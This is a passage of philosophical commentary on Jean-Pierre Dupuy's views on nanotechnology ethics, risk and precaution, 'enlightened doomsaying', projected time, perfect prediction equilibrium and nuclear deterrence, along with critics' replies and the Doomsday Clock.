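Dupuy thinks that Christianity and science have together removed the sacred limits that people once obeyed. A free society therefore has to limit itself, and he argues that nature used to help because it was independent of human wishes. People lose that help if they remake nature to suit themselves. They also lose confidence in their own judgement if they think of their minds as machines, which is the paradox he had already found in cybernetics. Dupuy gives a serious account of why limits are hard to justify, but he does not say where to put them, and Jeremiah's rule, which covers artificial people, is little help with an artificial cell.

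### What a calculation of risk leaves out

Dupuy complains that 90% of what he read on the ethics of nanotechnology treated ethics as the rational management of risk. He thinks this is as bad as a physicist confusing mass with weight. Ferrari (2010), in *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics*, also found that many authors framed the issues as risks and benefits, which supports Dupuy's complaint but doesn't confirm the 90% figure.

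Calculating a risk requires knowing that an outcome is harmful, how likely it is, and how much the people affected would mind. The NSF report predicted a change of civilisation, and Dupuy says nobody can know these things about such a change. His best reason is that the change would alter the values people use to judge it. In 1982 a US presidential commission on genetic engineering noted that if people could keep altering their own characters, the idea of a person as someone fairly stable might become outdated, along with ethical attitudes. The commission called this uncertainty, but Dupuy calls it indeterminacy because there is no fact yet to be uncertain about. He jokes that a committed Bayesian would still assign probabilities to future systems of values.

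The objection is good against attempts to weigh the harms and benefits of a new civilisation, but it has less force against ordinary regulation. Dupuy and Grinbaum themselves say that most of the nanotechnology of their day consisted of new materials whose main problem was toxicity. People already agree that poisoning is bad, and toxicologists can measure how likely it is.

Dupuy also objects that philosophers working on nanoethics apply ready-made doctrines to new problems, though he thinks the norms have to emerge from the problems themselves. They also judge only the technique, when technology, as he defines it, includes the talk and dreams that surround the technique. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Arendt noticed that people greeted it as a step towards escaping from the earth, a wish that science fiction had expressed long before. Dupuy concludes that such dreams help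 to cause what engineers later build, so nanoethicists should study the science fiction that most reports carefully exclude.

### Precaution and the Bayesian reply

Dupuy and Grinbaum criticise the precautionary principle, which looks like an alternative to this kind of calculation. Under the French version, the Barnier law of 1995, lack of certainty must not delay "effective and proportionate" measures, at an acceptable cost, against a risk of grave and irreversible damage. They ask how a measure can be proportionate to unknown damage. Their deeper objection is that the lawmakers treated all uncertainty as missing knowledge that more research could supply. Research sometimes uncovers complications that leave decision-makers less sure. Some systems also change abruptly past a tipping point, and there may be no warning until it is too late.

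They also argue that people cannot always tell when the principle applies. To invoke it, people must know that they lack knowledge, but they may be unaware of what they don't know. Dupuy and Grinbaum say that the principle invalidates itself when applied to itself. That goes too far, because if nobody has tested a new nanoparticle for toxicity, a regulator knows what is missing and can act on it. The principle doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of, but neither would any rule that starts from a named danger.

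A Bayesian has a more general reply. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage treated a probability as the degree of belief shown in a person's choices. A person can therefore give even a unique event a probability, without any record of past cases, and revise it as evidence comes in. Suppose that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units and avoiding it would mean a loss of 5. If someone believes that the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss is 10, so avoiding it is worthwhile.

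A Bayesian can in principle assign a probability to crossing a tipping point, although Dupuy and Grinbaum say that tipping points create uncertainty that probability cannot describe. Suppose that a lake will collapse at some level of pollution between 0 and 100, and that every level seems equally likely. If the pollution has reached 40 and the lake is still healthy, the tipping point must lie in the remaining 60 units, so adding 10 more carries a 1 in 6 chance of collapse.

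The problem is that the result depends mostly on the assumed range, since we have no experience of such lakes. If the range had been 0 to 1,000, the same 10 units would carry a chance of about 1 in 96. A Bayesian can work out what follows from a belief but cannot tell whether the belief is sound.

Dupuy and Grinbaum rely more on psychology. They use Daniel Ellsberg's example of two urns, one with ten red and ten black balls and the other with twenty red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People may bet on either colour from either urn. By Savage's theory they should never strictly prefer the known urn. If they think the other contains twelve red balls, for example, they can bet on red there and have a 60% chance. Yet many people prefer the known urn. Dupuy and Grinbaum infer that people without information or experience do not invent probabilities, and that they tend to do nothing when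 faced with something unprecedented.

This may correctly describe how people behave, but it does not refute Savage's advice on how they ought to choose. Dupuy and Grinbaum even call the preference for the known urn irrational. Dupuy's point about values is harder for a Bayesian to answer, because someone must decide what counts as a loss before anyone can compute an expected loss. Dupuy and Grinbaum also think that precaution does not address another obstacle, people's failure to believe in a catastrophe they know is coming.

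### Visions and laboratories

The philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann thinks that much of this debate is about the wrong things. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) describes how writers begin with something that might happen and end by treating it as though it already had. If doctors could ever abolish ageing, for example, they would indeed have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder, but some enthusiasts go on to suggest that anyone who doubts the research today is already complicit in murder. Nordmann blames opponents of enhancement as well as supporters, because both make an unbelievable future seem more credible. He says ethical concern is scarce and people should direct it at existing technologies such as deep-brain stimulation, which can change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch.

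Dupuy escapes part of this criticism because he attacks ideas that people hold now, and Nordmann cites him with approval for this. But in *Knots and Strands* Nordmann also warns that promoters of nanotechnology invited ethicists in on the principle that "if it has social impact, it must be real". A philosopher who insists on taking science fiction seriously may be helping the promoters. In *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, Nordmann adds that Dupuy trusts engineers to succeed in harnessing self-organisation, although it was not at all clear that they would. He suggests that Dupuy could leave the future out altogether, show people the paradise that nanotechnologists have in mind, and ask whether they find it enticing.

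Guchet and Legallais tested the NBIC vision against laboratory work on iLite, a French project to build a bioartificial liver. The engineers grow liver cells that organise themselves into small spheres inside beads of alginate, a gel-like material, and then try to combine them with blood vessels and bile ducts. They don't know all the functions of a liver or how the body grows one. In early trials the beads broke down for unknown reasons. Regulators do not allow the cells to be used with patients, so the engineers would have to repeat even a successful result with other cells. For now, they hope only to keep a patient alive until a transplant.

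This case partly confirms Dupuy's account of engineering. The iLite team starts from the structure of the organ, expects the functions to follow, and depends on self-organisation, as von Neumann might have predicted. But when the beads surprised them, they counted it as a setback. Guchet and Legallais describe engineers who work patiently with difficult materials and aim neither to master nature nor to lose control of it. They agree with Dupuy that the NBIC vision was hubristic, but say its main fault was that it completely misrepresented what engineers do. One project cannot represent a whole field, but Dupuy based his account largely on visionaries and offered no comparable study of a laboratory.

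The vision soon became more modest. In 2004 a European Commission expert group, whose report Nordmann drafted, proposed engineering "for" the body and mind rather than "of" them, with research aimed at agreed social needs. Guchet and Legallais report that when Roco reviewed ten years of American nanotechnology in 2011, he no longer mentioned human enhancement as the guiding vision, though he still wanted the technologies to converge. Roco, Bainbridge and colleagues (2013), in *Converging knowledge, technology, and society*, then widened the subject to convergence for the benefit of society. According to the Wilson Center's *Leading Scientists Discuss Converging Technologies*, the study's sponsors included the NSF, NASA and the Department of Defense. In 2019 Guchet and Legallais wrote that the original, all-embracing vision had not come true, and that in many fields nanotechnology had supplied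 convenient tools but no new concepts.

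## How could announcing a catastrophe help to prevent it?

People often know that a disaster is coming but do not believe it. Dupuy and Grinbaum think this disbelief stops people from acting at least as much as uncertainty does. They say that before anyone talked of precaution, governments acted only after a catastrophe had happened. They cite the English researcher David Fleming, who proposed that a community admits a risk only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. On this view, a town that can build a flood wall will admit the danger of flooding sooner than a town that can do nothing about it.

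Dupuy's remedy is enlightened doomsaying, which means treating the catastrophe as fixed in the future in order to find the will to prevent it.

### Knowing without believing

In *Penser les événements extrêmes* (2010), Dupuy observes that a catastrophe seems impossible until it happens and then quickly seems normal. He blames a failure of imagination, because people can now destroy far more than they can picture. Defilippi (2021), in *L'Horloge de la fin du monde* ("The doomsday clock"), adds a more practical cause. A society that depends on fossil fuels needs time, money and much coordination to change, so its members may resign themselves to the danger. If he is right, making people believe in the catastrophe will not be enough to make them act.

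Disbelief can even come from good reasoning. Dupuy borrows a parable from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot about a sailor crossing a body of water in thick fog. It may be a pond or an ocean, and he can't see the far shore until he is within a day of it. The sizes vary so that crossings longer than any given length average a fixed multiple of that length. If the multiple is 2, the sailor should expect a crossing of 10 days in total after 5 days at sea, and 40 days in total after 20. The time he expects to have left grows from 5 days to 20, and it is longest just before the shore appears.

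Dupuy thinks speculators were in this position before the financial crisis of 2008. He concludes that the more reason people have for optimism, the more they should be on their guard, since the end is probably near. But the sailor was right to think the shore was probably far away. Dupuy's other reason, that the later the end comes, the more violent it will be, is better.

The moral side of the theory comes from Hans Jonas, a German philosopher who had studied at Freiburg alongside Günther Anders. Jonas argued that modern technology is so powerful that people have a duty to foresee its consequences. But that power also makes the consequences impossible to foresee, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. He concluded that when the stakes are this high, weighing probabilities is irresponsible, and people must look at the worst case and make sure it never happens. He also thought fear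 was useful, because imagining a loss shows people what they value most.

Dupuy adds an argument from moral luck, the idea that how much blame people deserve can depend on things outside their control. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black, betting on black is right even if the ball drawn is white. But people judge a drunk driver who skids across a pedestrian crossing far more harshly if a child was there than if the crossing was empty. Dupuy thinks humanity is in the driver's position, so people should act now with the judgement of their descendants in mind.

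Moral luck is controversial, and many people would say the driver was equally reckless either way. On that view, he was already wrong to get into the car, so ordinary reasoning about risk is enough to condemn him.

### Two ways of picturing time

Dupuy calls the everyday picture of time "occurring time". It is a decision tree with a fixed past and an open future. Preventing an accident means taking a branch on which it doesn't happen, and the accident remains something that could have happened. Dupuy thinks people who picture the future this way don't feel that it is real, so they find nothing in it to fear.

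Projected time is a loop in which people take the future as fixed and react to what they expect, and their reactions bring that future about. If the future were going to be different, people would have expected something different and acted differently, so the past would have been different too. Philosophers call this counterfactual dependence, and it doesn't require causes to work backwards in time.

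A forecaster who wants to be right in projected time has to find a fixed point, a forecast that still comes true after people have reacted to it. Suppose that 90,000 cars will use a motorway if nobody makes a forecast, and that one driver stays at home for every two cars in the forecast. A forecast of 80,000 keeps 40,000 drivers at home, so only 50,000 turn up. A forecast of 60,000 keeps 30,000 at home, so 60,000 turn up, as forecast. In ordinary prevention the forecast doesn't have to come true, so a forecaster might still announce 80,000 to keep the road clear. Dupuy suspects the French traffic service Bison Futé of doing something similar.

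Dupuy's best example of projected time is French economic planning. The economist Roger Guesnerie wrote that the planners wanted an image of the future optimistic enough to be desirable and credible enough to make people bring it about. If steelmakers believe that demand will grow, they build new plants, and their orders help demand to grow. A forecast can also do harm by helping to bring itself about. In *Crisis and the Sacred* (2013), Dupuy argues that an economic crisis starts when someone foresees and announces it, not on the predicted date. A prophet of doom therefore needs to know whether people will react by preventing the disaster or by causing it.

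Dupuy and Grinbaum turned Guesnerie's formula into a method they call ongoing normative assessment, which they describe as a practice for everyone from a single scientist to a whole society. Through research and public debate, people keep producing an image of the future that is attractive and credible, or one that is repulsive and credible enough to make them block it. The image can't be too rosy to believe or so hopeless that it paralyses people, and a warning has to come late enough to be credible but early enough to be useful. The assessment has to be ongoing because the people making it belong to the system they are predicting, and each new prediction changes that system. It is normative because they must also keep revising the standards they judge by.

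As an example, they quote Sir John Stevens, the head of London's police, who said in 2004 that a terrorist attack would inevitably get through and that his job was to make sure it didn't. But he may only have meant that some attack would probably succeed one day and that he would try to stop each one. Explaining that requires no new theory of time. The method also leaves open who decides how frightening the image should be.

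### Peter, Mary and perfect prediction

A small game illustrates how reasoning in a loop can change what people do. Peter first decides whether to trust Mary in a deal. If he trusts her, she can repay him or cheat.

| What happens | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter declines | 0 | 0 |
| Peter trusts Mary and she repays | 1 | 1 |
| Peter trusts Mary and she cheats | −1 | 2 |

Game theorists usually solve such games by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move. Mary prefers 2 to 1, so she would cheat. Peter foresees this and declines, so both get 0, although both would have preferred 1.

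In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) suppose instead that both players know in advance how the game will end. If it were going to end with Mary cheating, Peter would have foreseen this and declined, so Mary would never have had the chance to cheat. The players can rule out that ending because it contradicts itself. Mary can then only repay if Peter trusts her, and since he prefers the 1 he gets from repayment to the 0 he gets from declining, he trusts her and she repays.

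Mary's reasoning resembles one answer to Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. "Two-boxers" say that the money is already there or not, so taking both boxes always gains an extra $1,000. "One-boxers" reply that if they took both, the predictor would have foreseen it and they would get only $1,000. When Mary repays, she reasons like a one-boxer, with Peter as the predictor.

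Fourny and colleagues proved that every game of a certain class has exactly one such equilibrium, and that no other outcome is better for both players. The game must be finite, the players must take turns and see every earlier move, chance must play no part, and no player may be indifferent between two outcomes. Each player must also reason as a one-boxer and know that the other does. Their predictions don't have to be perfect, as long as the players believe they are. The equilibrium is not always better for both players than the outcome of backward induction. In *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019), Fourny extended the idea to games in which players can't see all the earlier moves. These games never have more than one such equilibrium, but some have none.

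The proof shows which ending is consistent with perfect prediction, but it does not show that Mary ought to repay. Once Peter has trusted her, she can gain by cheating, and a two-boxer would say she should. Fourny and colleagues answer that there is more than one way to be rational. They quote the economist David Kreps, who wrote in a 2009 comment on Dupuy and others that people behave differently in different situations, and that he saw no reason to call one universal model "rational". This answer is compatible with Dupuy's theory, but it also counts against treating projected time as the only rational way to think about catastrophe.

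Reasoning as though one's choices could affect the past can also lead to mistakes. Dupuy (1994), in *Temps et rationalité* ("Time and rationality"), had found such mistakes in Newcomb problems such as the statistician Ronald Fisher's smoking case. If a gene caused both the wish to smoke and lung cancer, giving up smoking would suggest that a person lacked the gene but would not protect them from cancer. Mary has more reason to think this way than the smoker does, because Peter's decision depends on his prediction of what she will do, while whether the smoker has the gene does not depend on any prediction.

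### A prophecy that defeats itself

In the game, the bad ending is ruled out because it is impossible. A prophet of doom has the harder task of convincing people that the disaster is real so that it will not happen. Dupuy names this paradox after both Hans Jonas and the biblical prophet Jonah, whose name in French is also Jonas. Jonah had to announce the destruction of Nineveh, but its people repented and God spared the city.

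Suppose people act only if they believe the catastrophe is coming, and their action always works. If the prophet announces the catastrophe, they prevent it. If he announces that all will be well, they do nothing and it happens. Neither forecast comes true, so there is no fixed point. As Dupuy admits, prevention doesn't even make sense in projected time, because an event in neither the present nor the future counts as impossible, and nobody has a reason to prevent something impossible.

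Dupuy found his answer in nuclear deterrence, which faces two similar problems. A country that has suffered a first strike would have to be mad to retaliate and start a war that would destroy everyone, so its threat is not credible. Most deterrents also have to fail sometimes. Courts punish some criminals, which shows everyone else that crime has consequences, but even one failure of nuclear deterrence would be catastrophic.

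The theory of existential deterrence, which Dupuy takes from the strategist Bernard Brodie and the philosopher David Lewis, does not depend on threats. The weapons' existence is enough to make leaders careful, because they do not want to tempt fate. According to Dupuy, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary in the 1960s, recalled that humanity came close to destroying itself dozens of times in the Cold War. McNamara put its survival down to luck. Dupuy thinks these near misses also kept the danger real enough to deter anyone.

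Dupuy therefore treats nuclear war as a fate that only an accident can bring about, and the accident may never happen. He rewrites Guesnerie's formula to call for an image of the future that is repulsive and credible enough to make people prevent that future, "barring an accident". He says deterrence works, with probability 1 − ε, because it has a very small probability ε of failing. If ε were exactly 0, the future would contain no catastrophe to frighten anyone.

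Dupuy distinguishes this from the ordinary idea that a small risk keeps people careful, because projected time has no separate branches on which the accident does and doesn't happen. He compares the fixed point to a quantum superposition of the two states. He also says that an event becomes necessary only when it happens, and looks inevitable from then on. For example, in January 1995 a French polling institute said that if Édouard Balladur won the presidential election in May, people would be able to say that the election had been decided in advance. Balladur lost, so nobody could say that. In *The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy concludes that it is not contradictory to believe that the future is both necessary and indeterminate.

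The election is a poor model for prevention, though. If an event becomes necessary only when it happens, a catastrophe that hasn't happened isn't yet necessary, and people who want to prevent it can say that without a new theory of time. The quantum comparison also doesn't explain how anyone could hold both beliefs.

Another problem is how long the method can work. In 2010 Dupuy wrote that fate might overlook humanity for a very long time, but not forever. In the later book he says people may be able to postpone the catastrophe indefinitely. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century without one is about 37%. To postpone the catastrophe indefinitely, people would have to keep reducing the risk towards zero. But on Dupuy's account they stay careful because the danger is real, so reducing it would gradually remove their reason to be careful.

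Dupuy himself doubts that deterrence is the main reason there has been no nuclear war. Pure deterrence requires a country to leave itself open to attack so that its enemy can be sure it won't strike first, and armed forces have seldom accepted this. If he is right, the absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence that treating a catastrophe as fate helps to prevent it.

### Why deterrence is still an abomination

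Dupuy thinks that merely possessing nuclear weapons is "a moral abomination", even if deterrence works. *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (2021) starts from a conflict between two kinds of ethics. Suppose the United States can keep the peace only by threatening to kill a million North Korean civilians. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will say it is right to intend to kill them. A deontologist, who judges acts by whether they break a moral rule, will say that killing a million people is wrong, so intending to do it is also wrong.

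Defenders of deterrence can reply that leaders form the intention so that they will never have to carry it out. Dupuy argues that existential deterrence makes things worse, even though it requires no intention at all and so seems easier to defend. In projected time there is no difference between what a country could do and what it does, so a country that has the means to kill a billion people has "already, as it were, killed them".

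This conclusion is hard to accept. If a country keeps its weapons for centuries without using them, which Dupuy concedes is possible, there will be no victims. A simpler reason to condemn deterrence is that it puts millions of people at risk of death without their consent.

### Which catastrophe to announce

Dupuy tells people to concentrate on the worst possible outcome, whatever its probability. That may not settle what to do, because people face many possible catastrophes. Someone who fears a reactor accident may want to close nuclear power stations, while someone who fears climate change may want to build more of them.

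He also says that in the nuclear age we must treat every alert from an early warning system as true, even if it is false. This may be sensible if it means preparing for the worst. But if officers launch missiles in response to a false alarm, they will cause the war they feared.

In *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, a largely admiring review of the English edition of Dupuy's 2002 book, Childs (2025) wishes Dupuy had explained how natural, human-caused and mixed catastrophes are related. The difference matters because the loop works only if people's reactions can change the outcome. An announcement might help people to prevent a war, but it can only help them to prepare for an earthquake.

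The French foresight journal Futuribles called the 2002 book essential reading and a challenge to its own field, where people are discouraged from thinking that the worst is bound to happen. Many foresight specialists write scenarios of several possible futures, a method that grew out of work by Gaston Berger in the 1950s. Dupuy and Grinbaum accuse them of confusing a future that is not yet settled with one that is merely unknown.

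Dupuy has also quarrelled with two writers who agree with him about the danger, the French "collapsologists" Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens, who study the coming collapse of industrial society. According to *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time* (Declerck and Macraigne, 2025), Dupuy accuses the pair of closing off the future by using scientific data and models to present the collapse as certain. He agrees that people will take a catastrophe seriously only if it seems inevitable. But he thinks it must also stay partly indeterminate, or people will become fatalists and do nothing.

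The distinction between necessity and certainty matters to Dupuy because he thinks necessity is a fact about the world, while certainty is a state of someone's knowledge. It is a subtle distinction to rely on in public, since someone told that a disaster is inevitable may despair just as much as someone told that it is certain. Declerck and Macraigne think each side has misread the other and the dispute is largely unfounded. They propose returning to Berger's distinction between an event and a situation, which might suit slow disasters such as climate change that have no single date for a prophet to announce.

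Defilippi offers the Doomsday Clock as a successful example of enlightened doomsaying. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published it since 1947, with midnight standing for the end of civilisation. The artist Martyl Langsdorf first set it at seven minutes to midnight because that looked right to her. The scientists moved it to two minutes in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested thermonuclear weapons, back to seventeen in 1991, and to 100 seconds in 2020. They now also consider climate change, biological threats and technologies such as artificial intelligence. Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the *Bulletin*'s founders, wanted to "frighten men into rationality". Defilippi argues that the Clock helps people to believe what they know, uses fear in the service of reason, and makes people look at the present from the point of view of the end.

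But the Clock's hands can move backwards, which suggests an open future more than a fixed one. Defilippi calls the Clock successful because it has kept up with new threats and combines reason with emotion, but says its effect on the public still needs study. He also warns that politicians and companies could exploit the same fear, and that a society might give up its freedoms to survive. He calls this danger "despotic" catastrophism.
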